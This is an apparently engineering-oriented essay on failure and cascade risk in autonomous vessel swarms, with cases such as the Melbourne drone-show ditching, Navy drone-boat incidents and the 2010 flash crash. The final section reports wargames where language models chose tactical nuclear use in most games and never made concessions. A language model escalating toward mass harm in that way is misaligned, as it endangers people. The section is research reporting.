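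In a line whose vehicles use only relative position and speed, the variance of each gap also grows in proportion to *M*, so a gap that is safe among 10 vehicles may not be safe among 100. With drag, the gap errors stay bounded. These calculations by Bamieh and colleagues only partly support their statement that the wandering is "not a safety issue" because the gaps are well controlled. The calculations also leave out any drift of the whole formation, such as when a current carries every vessel the same way.

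### How delay and extra links destabilise a swarm

More links might seem to be the answer, since distant vessels could then correct one another directly. But every correction depends on a message that arrives late. Liu, Somarakis and Motee (2023), in *Risk of Cascading Collisions in Network of Vehicles with Delayed Communication*, modelled this for a line of *n* vehicles that exchange messages over a fixed network. Vehicle *i* has position *xᵢ* and speed *vᵢ*, which change as

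d*xᵢ* = *vᵢ* d*t*
d*vᵢ* = *uᵢ* d*t* + *g* d*ξᵢ*

Here *g* is the strength of the random pushes d*ξᵢ*, which are independent for each vehicle. The controller orders the acceleration

*uᵢ* = Σⱼ *kᵢⱼ*[(*vⱼ* − *vᵢ*) + *β*(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ* − (*j* − *i*)*r*)]

using positions and speeds from *τ* seconds earlier. The target gap is *r*. The gain *kᵢⱼ* sets how strongly vehicle *i* reacts to vehicle *j* and is zero if they have no link, while *β* sets the weight of position errors relative to speed errors.

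Whether the line settles depends on the network's eigenvalues, which give the total strength of the corrections for particular patterns of movement. Suppose all the gains are 1 per second. In a line where each vessel hears only its neighbours, the strongest correction occurs when fast and slow vessels alternate. A vessel that is 1 metre a second too fast, between two that are 1 metre a second too slow, receives a correction of 2 from each neighbour, or 4 in total. If all 100 vessels hear one another, one fast vessel and one slow one are enough to produce the strongest correction. The fast vessel receives a correction of 2 from the slow one and 1 from each of the other 98, or 100 in total. The largest eigenvalue is just under 4 for the first network and exactly 100 for the second.

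If only speeds mattered, a pattern with eigenvalue *λ* would follow d*v*/d*t* = −*λv*(*t* − *τ*). When the corrections arrive a quarter of a cycle late, they supply exactly the push that keeps the vessels swinging. This happens at a delay of π/(2*λ*), and with any longer delay the swings grow. Every eigenvalue except the zero that describes the whole line moving together must therefore satisfy

*λτ* < π/2

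The delay must stay below π/200, or about 0.016 seconds, for 100 fully connected vessels, but it can be as long as 0.39 seconds for the simple line.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because correcting position errors tightens the limit. The full condition also requires *βτ* < *a*/tan *a*, where *a* is the angle between 0 and π/2 for which *a* sin *a* = *λτ*. When *β* is 1 per second, the limit for the line falls to 0.32 seconds, while the limit for the fully connected network hardly changes.

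The links do harm here because each one adds to the total correction. If each vessel divided its gains by the number of vessels it listens to, the largest eigenvalue of the fully connected network would fall to 100/99, and the first condition would allow a delay of 1.56 seconds. This is about twice the delay allowed for the line with its gains halved. An assessor should check how the software combines reports as well as how many it receives.

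Without that division, a swarm that is stable at sea could become unstable near port. Suppose each vessel reacts with unit gain to every vessel in radio range, and messages take 0.3 seconds. The line is stable as long as each vessel receives messages only from its neighbours. If six vessels bunch up at a harbour entrance and all receive one another's messages, the largest eigenvalue is at least 6 and the delay must stay below 0.26 seconds. The actual delay exceeds that limit, so the vessels' speeds would swing more and more widely while they have the least room to manoeuvre.

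If the patrol's position reports arrive ten seconds late, the eigenvalues must stay below 0.157 per second. In a line, each vessel could then speed up or slow down by at most 0.04 m/s² for each 1 m/s difference between its speed and a neighbour's. Such weak corrections would let wind and waves push the vessels further out of place.

### The risk of a second collision given a first

If the line is stable, the random pushes and the corrections eventually balance. The gaps then follow a joint normal distribution with mean *r*. With equal noise on every vehicle, the covariance of gaps *i* and *j*, which measures how they vary together, is

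*σᵢⱼ* = (*g*²*τ*³/2π) Σ *cᵢₘcⱼₘ* *f*(*λₘτ*, *βτ*)

The sum covers every pattern *m* except the one in which the whole line moves together. The factor *cᵢₘ* is how much pattern *m* changes gap *i*. The factor *f* measures how strongly the noise excites the pattern, and it grows without limit as the pattern approaches instability.

For the range of gains that Liu and colleagues studied, *f* cannot fall below about 25.5, so the variance of every gap is at least 8.1*g*²*τ*³ in any network. The minimum gap error therefore grows as *τ*^1.5, and a tenfold increase in delay makes it about 32 times as large.

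Suppose that somebody sees gap *i* close to zero, which the model counts as a collision. If *σᵢ* and *σⱼ* are the standard deviations of the two gaps and *ρ* is the correlation between them, gap *j* now has

mean = *r*(1 − *ρσⱼ*/*σᵢ*)
variance = *σⱼ*²(1 − *ρ*²)

If every gap in the patrol has a mean of 500 metres and a standard deviation of 100 metres, the chance that a given gap is zero or less at a random moment is about 3 in 10 million. If another gap has closed and the correlation *ρ* between the two is 0.3, the mean falls to 350 metres and the chance rises about 400 times, to about 1 in 8,000. A negative correlation raises the mean and lowers the chance. In a fully connected network, neighbouring gaps have a correlation of −0.5, because a vessel that drops back from the one ahead comes closer to the one behind. One closed gap then raises the mean of the next to 750 metres.

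Liu, Somarakis and Motee (2021), in *Risk of Cascading Failures in Time-Delayed Vehicle Platooning*, point out that the correlation between the two collisions depends on the delay and the network but not on the strength of the noise. So calmer weather would make both collisions rarer without weakening the correlation.

To measure how bad the bad cases are, Liu and colleagues use average value-at-risk. Value-at-risk at level *ε* is the gap that separates the smallest share *ε* of gaps from the rest. Average value-at-risk is the mean of the gaps below that point:

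V@R = inf{*z* : P(*d* < *z*) > *ε*}
AV@R = E[*d* | *d* < V@R]

At *ε* = 0.1, a patrol gap with no known collision elsewhere has a value-at-risk of 372 metres, meaning the gap is smaller than that 10% of the time. The average value-at-risk (AV@R) is the gap's average size on those occasions, about 325 metres. After a collision at a gap with *ρ* = 0.3, it falls to 183 metres. Liu and colleagues convert AV@R into a risk score, *r*/AV@R − *c*, where *c* is a chosen constant. The score is zero if the formula gives a negative number and infinite if AV@R is zero or less. With *c* = 1.1, as in their simulations, that collision raises the patrol's score from 0.44 to 1.64.

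They simulated 20 vehicles with a target gap of 2, a delay of 0.04 and *β* = 1, and compared several networks.

| Network | Noise strength *g* | Risk elsewhere after one pair collides |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.1 | highest near the collision, falling with distance |
| Ring, one neighbour on each side | 1 | lower for the adjacent pair, but raised for others nearby |
| Ring, five neighbours on each side | 10 | closer to the fully connected pattern |
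| Fully connected | 10 | lower for the adjacent pair, unchanged for the rest |

The scores for different networks are not directly comparable, because the fully connected vehicles received pushes 100 times as strong as those in the line, but the patterns are still informative. A fully connected network confines the effect of a collision to the adjacent pairs, if the delay is short enough for the network to be stable. In a line, the effect spreads to other pairs. Ten collisions split into two groups raised the line's overall risk more when the groups were farther apart.

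Adding a longer link to the line reduced the risk of a first collision more, but a medium-length link reduced the risk of a second collision most. Removing a link from the fully connected network affected only the vehicles it had joined, and the size of the effect did not depend on the link's length.

The results for several earlier collisions are less reliable. Liu and colleagues report in one example that more collisions in a line tend to lower the risk to the remaining pairs, but in a later case study they report that more collisions raise it. Their formula for the mean gap after several collisions also has a minus sign where there should be a plus, which would reverse the effect of a positive correlation. *Emergence of Cascading Risk and Role of Spatial Locations of Collisions* (Liu, Somarakis and Motee, 2022) gives the correct formula.

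The model in all three papers only calculates what one closed gap implies about the others. It leaves out the physical effects of a collision, so its vehicles could pass through one another. A real collision might leave a wreck that the next vehicle hits, or make the surviving vehicles work harder to cover the gap. The model is also linear, so engines never reach their limits, and one-dimensional, so no vehicle can steer around another. All messages have the same delay, and the network never changes, although in practice jamming would remove links and bunching would add them.

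The model describes the steady state at a single moment, but the patrol lasts 72 hours. If each of the 99 gaps took a new, independent value every minute, there would be 427,680 chances for a collision. At 3 in 10 million each, the chance of at least one collision is about 12%. This estimate depends on the far tail of a normal distribution, where a gust or steering fault left out of the noise term could easily matter more than the modeled noise.

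## Modelling chain failures and failures with a shared cause

If a collision or breakdown starts a chain failure, an assessor can use three models to estimate how far it would spread. A branching model counts how many further failures each failure causes. In a load model, the surviving vessels take on a lost vessel's work, and the assessor checks which of them become overloaded. In a network model, the assessor removes vessels or radio links until the swarm splits into groups that cannot reach one another. A storm or software fault that strikes many vessels at once needs a separate calculation.

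### How far a chain of failures runs

The branching ratio *R* is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. If *R* is 0.5, then 100 first failures cause about 50 more, which cause about 25, and so on. For any *R* below 1, the expected total for each first failure, including the first, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

This gives 2 failures at *R* = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95, so small errors in *R* matter most when *R* is close to 1. If the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare, independent events, an estimate of 0.9 from 360 observed failures has a standard error of 0.05. The true total could therefore easily be 7 or 20.

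The patrol expects θ = 0.72 first failures in 72 hours. If *R* stays the same however many vessels have gone, the chance of losing exactly *n* vessels is

*P*(*n*) = θ(θ + *Rn*)^(*n*−1) e^(−θ−*Rn*)/*n*!

| *R* | Expected losses per patrol | Chance of losing 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | about 4 in 10²³ |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | about 1 in 900 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | about 1 in 12 |

The limit for swarm failure was one mission in 1,000. At *R* = 0.5 the patrol already slightly exceeds this limit, although it loses fewer than two vessels on average.

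When *R* is above 1, each round of failures is on average larger than the last, and the sum has no finite value. Many chains still stop early by luck. The chance *s* that a chain does not stop this way satisfies

*s* = 1 − e^(−*Rs*)

which gives about 18% at *R* = 1.1 and 58% at *R* = 1.5. At 1.1, there is a 38% chance that five first failures in a row all come to nothing, so a navy could easily conclude from its first few failures that chains die out. A chain that keeps going eventually runs short of vessels. If each failure strikes at random, some of the damage falls on vessels that have already sunk, and the same equation gives the share of a large fleet that such a chain destroys, again about 18% or 58%.

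### Why the branching ratio rises during a mission

*R* depends on how much slack the surviving vessels have, and a long mission uses up slack. If the patrol brings a few spare vessels, they can replace the first losses, and *R* stays near zero. Once the spares are used up, the two neighbours of a lost vessel must extend their patrols. With full batteries, each might have a 10% chance of failing from the extra work, which makes *R* 0.2. On the third day, with little charge left, the chance might be 60%, which makes *R* 1.2. If the survivors have also moved closer together, they have less time to avoid a wreck.

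*Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (Zhang, Furqan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 458 papers on drones, notes that flat batteries often force operators to abort long missions. Vessels that set out together with the same batteries will run low at about the same time, so *R* rises across the whole group.

Averaging *R* over the mission hides this. If *R* is 0.4 for the first 54 hours and 1.2 for the last 18, its average is 0.6, and the formula predicts 2.5 failures for each first failure. But about one patrol in six has a first failure in those last 18 hours, when chains tend to grow. An eight-hour trial would end before *R* rises, so it would measure only 0.4.

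The total loss also depends on how quickly each failure causes the next. If this takes six hours, a chain that starts at hour 54 has time for three more rounds and about five losses in all. If it takes ten minutes, the chain has time for 108 rounds, so the same *R* can produce a much larger loss before the mission ends when failures are tightly coupled.

### Sharing out a lost vessel's work

A load model explains where *R* comes from. Suppose 100 vessels share the work equally, the survivors take over the work of any that are lost, and each vessel can carry up to 25% more than its normal load without failing. After 20 losses, each of the remaining 80 carries 100/80, or 1.25, times its normal load, which is just within the limit. The 21st loss pushes the load over the limit for the other 79 at once.

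If only the nearest vessel on each side takes over a lost vessel's work, the same margin does not prevent a chain of failures. The first loss leaves each neighbour with 1.5 times its normal load, so both fail. Each then passes its work to the next vessel along, which has to carry 2.5 times its normal load, and the failures spread to both ends of the line.

Real vessels differ in how much they can take. Suppose they share the work equally, but their capacities are spread evenly between one and three times the normal load. One loss raises the load on each survivor by about 1%, which overloads half a vessel on average, so *R* is 0.5. If bad weather then multiplies everyone's work by *w*, and a share *s* of the fleet survives, each survivor carries *w*/*s*. The share of vessels that can carry this much is (3 − *w*/*s*)/2. Setting it equal to *s* gives

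*s* = (3 + √(9 − 8*w*))/4

With 10% more work than normal, the fleet loses about 14 vessels and then settles, with *R* at 0.74. With 12.5% more, it loses about 25, and *R* reaches 1. Beyond that, the equation has no solution and the whole fleet fails. Testers who saw about 14 vessels fail with 10% more work would have little reason to expect all 100 to fail with 13% more.

A swarm with enough spare capacity can keep working after it loses a member. Bafarassat and Coleri (2026), in *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection*, simulated four aircraft collecting readings from 15 groups of ground sensors for 100 seconds. Halfway through, they removed one aircraft. The average age of the latest readings rose from 2.93 seconds to 3.82, and to 4.03 in the last ten seconds. The three remaining aircraft took over the lost aircraft's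 sensors, and no group of sensors waited long enough to trigger the planner's emergency rule.

The average age rose by 30% when the work per aircraft rose by a third, so service declined roughly in proportion to the load. In separate runs that began with only three aircraft, the average age was 3.68 seconds, close to the level after the loss. But extra work could not have caused a second failure in this simulation, because the aircraft used only about a third of their energy supply in an ordinary run and nothing in the model wore out. The planner also learned of the loss at once and needed about ten seconds of computing for each simulated second. The result is good evidence that three aircraft can share the work of four, but it does not provide a value of *R* for a three-day patrol.

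### When the network splits

A swarm can also stop working as a group while most of its vessels are intact. Zhang and colleagues counted 330 mentions of network disconnection in their survey, more than for any other threat. The count measures what researchers write about and is weak evidence of how often drones lose contact.

In a line of vessels, the effect of losses depends on radio range. If each vessel can reach only the next one, losing any vessel except those at the ends cuts the line. If each can reach two vessels in each direction, the line is cut only if two neighbours fail and neither is at an end. When 5 of the 100 vessels fail at random, the chance that at least two of them are neighbours is 19%. With 10 failures it is 63%, and with 20 it is 99%.

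Networks with less regular links have a sharper threshold. If the links are random and each surviving vessel has *z* of them on average, the largest connected group contains a share *g* of the survivors, where

*g* = 1 − e^(−*zg*)

This is the equation for a chain that does not die out, because following links from vessel to vessel is also a branching process. With three links per vessel, the largest group contains 94% of the survivors, and with two it contains 80%. With one or fewer, only small fragments remain. Vessels that are scattered over an area and can reach only those nearby need more links to form a large group, about 4.5 on average. With only 100 vessels, both thresholds are less sharp than the equations imply.

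Service can fail before the network splits. In another test, Bafarassat and Coleri placed their aircraft at the tips of a Y with arms two kilometres long. They ran the planner once with a reward for keeping the aircraft well connected and once with only a fixed minimum level of connectivity. Without the reward, the aircraft drifted towards the minimum. The planner then found no permissible action in 71% of the time steps, so the aircraft held their positions, and the average age of the readings rose from 5.8 seconds to 27.8. This is a single pair of runs, but it suggests that a swarm needs to keep its connectivity some margin above the point at which the network splits.

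A split can also start a chain failure on the patrol. If jamming cuts the line in half, the software in each half treats the other 50 vessels as sunk after a minute of silence. If each half then tries to patrol all 49.5 kilometres, every vessel's work doubles, but the fleet in the load example could survive an increase of at most 12.5%.

### Failures with a shared cause

None of these models covers a faulty update that stops every vessel in the same minute. Engineers often estimate that risk with the beta factor, *β*, the fraction of each vessel's failure rate that comes from events striking the whole group together. If *λ* is the failure rate, the chance of at least one such event in *T* hours is

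*P* = 1 − e^(−*βλT*)

On the patrol, *λ* is one failure in 10,000 hours and *T* is 72 hours. If *β* is 10%, the chance of a failure with a shared cause is about 7 in 10,000. Such a failure makes all 100 vessels fail, and independent failures add practically nothing to the risk, so the chance of swarm failure is also about 7 in 10,000.

The number of vessels does not appear in the formula, so adding spares of the same kind does not help. When *β* is 10%, shared events use up 72% of the swarm-failure budget, and at about 14% they use all of it. Varied software can lower *β*, because a fault in one version does not affect vessels running another.

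A navy could not easily detect the shared part in its own records. The expected loss is 0.72 vessels per patrol whether *β* is zero or 10%. At 10%, the chance of a patrol without loss is slightly higher, 52% instead of 49%, because the shared failures are concentrated in few missions. A shared event would occur about once in 1,400 patrols. The 10% is therefore an assumption, and the assessor has to defend it by listing what the vessels have in common, such as software, maps, batteries, satellite services and weather.

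The beta-factor model also assumes that every shared event sinks all the vessels, though a storm might sink only some. Suppose instead that each shared event has some probability of sinking each vessel, and that these events are frequent enough to still account for 10% of each vessel's failure rate.

| Chance that an event sinks a given vessel | Events per 10,000 patrols | Patrols in 10,000 with 20 or more losses |
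|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 7 |
| 50% | 14 | 14 |
| 25% | 29 | 26 |
| 10% | 72 | 0.1 |

The usual all-or-nothing assumption is therefore not the most cautious one. With the same *β*, events that each sink about a quarter of the fleet are four times as frequent as total losses and still large enough to count as swarm failure, so they exceed the budget.

Some shared causes have no meaningful hourly rate. If the timers in all the vessels overflow 149 hours after power-on, the overflow is certain on any longer run and impossible on a shorter one. The assessor has to look for such faults directly, because no value of *β* represents them.

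### Vessels that fail only in part

A partly failed vessel can do more harm to a swarm than one that sinks and stops sending messages. If its engine has died but its radio still reports "in position", it can hold up every vessel that waits for it. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield challenged the common assumption that swarms are robust and scalable by default. They modelled reliability and ran experiments in which they deliberately induced failures in robots that had to work as a team. When robots suffered the worst kind of partial failure, the whole system's reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew.

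Suppose that one failure in ten is partial, and that a single partly failed vessel can stall the whole patrol. The chance of at least one such failure in 72 hours is then 0.7% for 10 vessels, 7% for 100 and 51% for 1,000. Adding vessels helps the patrol survive complete failures, but it also makes a stall more likely.

Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, likewise writes that complete failures do little harm to a swarm, while adding robots does not fix the problems that partial failures cause. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) makes the same point and calls for active fault tolerance, in which the swarm finds and deals with its failing members. Both cite earlier research for the claim, so they are not independent confirmation. The finding also applies only where robots influence one another. If each vessel searched its own area and ignored the others, a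 partly failed one would spoil only its own area.

The assessor should therefore estimate *R* separately for the patrol's sinkings and partial failures. A combined figure could be low because sinkings are common and fairly harmless, even though each rare partial failure disrupts dozens of vessels.

### The Docklands accident

A shared cause set off collisions in a civilian light display over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour on 14 July 2023, and 427 of the 500 small quadcopters ended up in the water. Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, describes the accident in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025). Each aircraft flew its own scripted path from one timed waypoint to the next, as little as 1.5 metres from its neighbours. None had collision-avoidance sensors, so safety depended on every aircraft being in the right place at the right time.

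The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 at ground level, and the pilot knew that the wind was probably stronger higher up. The operator's wind plan allowed the crew to send up a single aircraft to check, but neither pilot realised that the plan was among the show documents. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, the client was waiting for a decision, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. When the copilot reached the checklist item about the pilot's confidence, the pilot answered "terrified", but the launch went ahead.

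| Time | Seconds after the launch command | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | 0 | The pilot orders the launch, and a ten-second countdown begins |
| 18:30:35 | 20 | The wind reading reaches 9.9 metres per second, and dozens of aircraft soon report that they are out of position |
| 18:31:11 | 56 | The swarm automatically sets off for the show area |
| 18:31:33 | 78 | The pilot sees aircraft at the top falling into others |
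| 18:31:43 | 88 | The pilot orders the swarm to loiter (hold position), but the command fails because no aircraft are selected |
| 18:31:48 | 93 | A second loiter command reaches every connected aircraft, and the first autopilot failure appears |
| 18:32:24 | 129 | The pilot tells the copilot to switch off the motors of a runaway aircraft |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | 135 to 155 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 aircraft |
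| 18:40:11 | 596 | The last working aircraft returns |

The wind reading peaked at 18.5 metres per second, 2.3 times the limit. Wind force grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so the aircraft faced about five times the force at the limit. The ground station displayed the wind speed throughout, but neither pilot knew about the display, which had come with a software update. The software gave no warning when the wind passed the limit.

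The loiter command succeeded but did not save the swarm, because the aircraft were already failing to hold their positions at full power. According to the manufacturer, their motors could no longer provide enough lift, and they slowly came down. The other fail-safe modes were not much better. Landing in place meant landing in the harbour. Returning all the aircraft to the launch site together would probably have caused many collisions, since they could not detect one another. An aircraft that crossed the virtual boundary around the show would try to return, and if it could not, its motors would shut down. At least 11 aircraft crossed that boundary.

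The ATSB's summary attributes most of the descents to fail-safe modes, but its detailed analysis suggests that most aircraft were still trying to loiter. The ground station's recording supports the detailed analysis. There is less evidence from the aircraft, because the operator could download flight logs only from those that stayed out of the water.

The wind was the shared cause, and it set off a chain failure of collisions. As many as 397 aircraft reported being out of position at the same moment, far more than collisions could explain. The ATSB does not say how many aircraft were lost to collisions alone. But if most came down for lack of lift, wider spacing would have prevented some collisions, and most of the swarm would still have ended up in the harbour.

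The aircraft in this accident did not react to one another's movements, so apart from physical contact there was little link between them to weaken. An analyst who treated the whole accident as a chain would miss this. If one first failure had led to all 427 losses, the branching formula would suggest an *R* of about 0.998, and the analyst would probably recommend weakening the links between aircraft. Because these aircraft did not coordinate in flight, the accident is also poor evidence about swarms that do. Such a swarm might have increased its spacing in the wind, or it might have spread the position errors further.

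The operator's later changes mostly deal with the shared cause:

- Single aircraft now test the wind in the show area before a launch.
- The launch sequence has several points at which the crew must decide whether to go on.
- Every show has two pilots whom the regulator has approved to fly swarms.
- Outsiders may not interrupt the crew at critical moments before a launch.

The new decision points might have helped most. After the first position errors, the swarm stayed above the launch site for about half a minute before leaving for the show area. The ATSB also recommended an active wind warning, which the manufacturer said was technically possible but had not committed to adding. None of the operator's changes gives the aircraft a way to avoid one another.

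A shared cause and a chain of failures can also together cause a loss that neither would be likely to cause alone. On the patrol, an event that gives each vessel a 10% chance of sinking sinks about ten vessels, which is rarely enough for swarm failure. If each loss then causes an average of half a further loss, the expected total is 20, and nearly half of such events cause swarm failure. The chance of swarm failure from these events rises from about 1 in 70,000 patrols to about 1 in 300. Calculating the two risks separately and adding them would miss most of this increase.

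### The US Navy's drone boats

Some accidents in the US Navy's 2025 drone-boat tests more closely resembled the patrol. A Reuters report carried by TRT World describes a test off California in which one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

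One unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. Without an official account, outsiders cannot tell whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one or had a fault of its own. The first case would be a chain failure with one link, and the second might be two separate faults or a shared one. An assessor can therefore use the collision as a test case, but cannot estimate *R* from it.

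A satellite outage is the clearest example of a shared cause at sea. In August 2025, a worldwide failure of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, interrupted a Navy test and left two dozen uncrewed boats bobbing off California for almost an hour, according to Business Recorder's *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. SatNews' *Starlink Outages Disrupt Navy Drone Tests as Pentagon Dependency Grows* (2026) describes the boats as drifting without control. Both accounts come from the same Reuters investigation, so they do not corroborate each other. That investigation used internal Navy documents as well as one person familiar with the matter, which makes it more credible than an anonymous claim alone.

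The same investigation found a problem that depended on load. In tests in April 2025, Starlink struggled to keep a solid connection because controlling many boats and aircraft at once needed so much data, NDTV reports. The tests "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", according to a Navy safety report. A test with two or three boats might not have revealed the problem.

The August outage sank no boats, as far as the published accounts show, but a similar one could be more dangerous for the patrol. Each patrol vessel stops automatically after an hour without contact. If the patrol relied on a single satellite service, an outage a few minutes longer than the one in August could make all 100 vessels stop at the same time, including any in the ferry lane.

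## Checking interactions with an opponent's automated systems

A patrol that handles its own faults well may still get into trouble when it meets an opponent's automated boats. Each side's software reacts to the other's actions, which creates a feedback loop that neither side designed.

Suppose each side answers with 1.1 times the other's last action, such as the number of boats it sends forward. One exchange, meaning one answer from each side, multiplies activity by 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. After 20 exchanges, activity has grown about 45-fold. If each side answers with 0.9 times the other's last action, activity falls to about 1.5% of its starting level. If the two sides' reaction ratios are *a* and *b*, activity after *n* exchanges is

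*xₙ* = (*ab*)ⁿ*x*₀

which grows whenever *ab* is above 1.

Two systems can each be stable against a copy of themselves and still be unstable together, if they respond differently to different actions. Suppose that both sides carry radio jammers and follow these rules:

| | For every 10 boats that approach | For every 10 jammers used against it |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | switches on 20 jammers | sends 3 boats |
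| Opponent | switches on 3 jammers | sends 20 boats |

When the patrol faces a copy of itself, 10 approaching boats lead to 20 jammers, then 6 boats, then 12 jammers, and the activity dies away. When the opponent faces a copy of itself, 10 boats lead to 3 jammers and then 6 boats, so the activity dies away too. But if the opponent sends 10 boats towards the patrol, the patrol switches on 20 jammers and the opponent responds with 40 boats. The numbers quadruple with every exchange until one side runs out of equipment.

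Neither navy can test this combination beforehand, because neither has the other's software. The patrol's assessor can measure how the patrol reacts but has to guess how the opponent's boats will react, and they may behave differently in war than in peacetime.

Reaction speed determines whether anyone has time to step in. If people on each side take half a day to answer, the 20 exchanges that produce 45-fold growth take 20 days. If software on each side answers in half a second, they take 20 seconds. Faster reactions therefore raise the damage potential of both swarms. One slow side slows the loop if the other waits for its answer. If the patrol always waits an hour before answering, 20 exchanges take about 20 hours, however fast the opponent's software is.

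### Accidental interaction and deliberate attack

Unlike a nuclear plant, a military system has an opponent trying to make it fail. Scharre lists six ways this competition can cause failures. Three need no attack: each side has incomplete information, events move faster, and the two sides' systems interact in ways nobody foresaw. In the other three, an opponent can hack a system, feed it false data (spoofing) or exploit its predictable responses, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking.

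Incomplete information and haste made a false alarm on 26 September 1983 more dangerous. A Soviet satellite warning system registered sunlight reflected off clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and he reported a malfunction. The Soviets had a hotline to Washington, but an American denial would have been weak evidence, because an attacker would also have denied launching missiles.

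Armed forces can miss bad interactions even among their own systems, which they are free to test together. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. The likely cause was electromagnetic interference, possibly from the unusual way the Army had arranged its radars. The operator readied the battery for a possible engagement, but it was in automatic mode and fired at once. Its missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

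An opponent can exploit the patrol's rules without access to its software. Because each vessel stops after an hour without contact, an opponent could halt all 100 in the ferry lane by jamming them for slightly longer than that. A failure rate is a poor measure of this risk because a condition that arises by chance once in a million hours can arise on the first day if someone creates it deliberately. The assessor should include accidental interactions in the failure calculations and analyse attacks separately, according to what an opponent knows and can do.

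The remedies can also conflict. If both sides published their boats' rules, each could check how the two sets of rules would interact before the boats met, but the published rules would be easier to exploit.

### The stock-market crash of May 2010

Scharre's main example of automated competitors interacting badly is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, two American market regulators. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its summary.

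At 2:32 p.m., an investment fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, but this time it took 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders, whose software trades rapidly, probably bought the first contracts. At 2:41 they began selling aggressively, and the extra trading volume made the fund's algorithm sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this feedback loop. Because the algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, the loop could sustain itself if each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute.

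The price fell by about 3% in four minutes. Then, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their morning level.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The pause followed a drop of 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second, according to testimony on behalf of the exchange (Duffy, 2010). CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' timeline supports its account. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

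The fund's algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the rest by about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the sale alone cannot explain the fall. In his statement *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton also concluded that there was no single culprit. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior CFTC official said that the trader's conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that contributed to the crash. Telling an accident from an attack will be even harder in combat than in a market that records every trade.

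The five-second pause worked because it halted trading in the contract for everyone at the same time. Elsewhere, many firms' trading systems paused individually when prices fell suddenly, and some firms then withdrew from the market. The separate pauses worsened this second crisis, in which so few buyers and sellers remained that some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

In combat, each side can pause only its own systems, because there is no equivalent of an exchange that can halt both. If the patrol's crew halts it, the opponent's software might stop because it has nothing to respond to, or it might treat the halted vessels as easy targets. The exchanges were also able to cancel more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades afterwards, whereas a collision can't be undone. Markets also have a natural correction that combat lacks, since low prices eventually attract buyers.

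In another respect, the analogy overstates the danger. A patrol vessel takes 97 seconds to cover 500 metres at 10 knots, so boats cannot close in on each other at the speed of share trading, but jamming, radar and decisions to fire can change that fast. The crash is good evidence that automated competitors can cause serious losses before people react, but an assessor can't use it to estimate how often two swarms would do so.

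### Wargames between language models

If language models planned for both sides, their reactions might vary with the situation and the opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games over 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

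The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and none chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 used them in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. A tester who ran only open-ended games would have greatly underestimated how likely it was to use them.

Testing a model against its own copy could be equally misleading. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the game reached nuclear use. Claude took that step, since GPT-5.2 never went beyond a nuclear demonstration. Because there was only one game of each kind, the results illustrate the problem of untested combinations but do not measure it.

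The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation, because the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The game also had an accident rule, which *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises. The rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and never made an action milder. It caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The other side could not tell that an accident had happened, which is realistic.

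War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes tests in which models avoided escalation, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the testers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The wording of a swarm's orders may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

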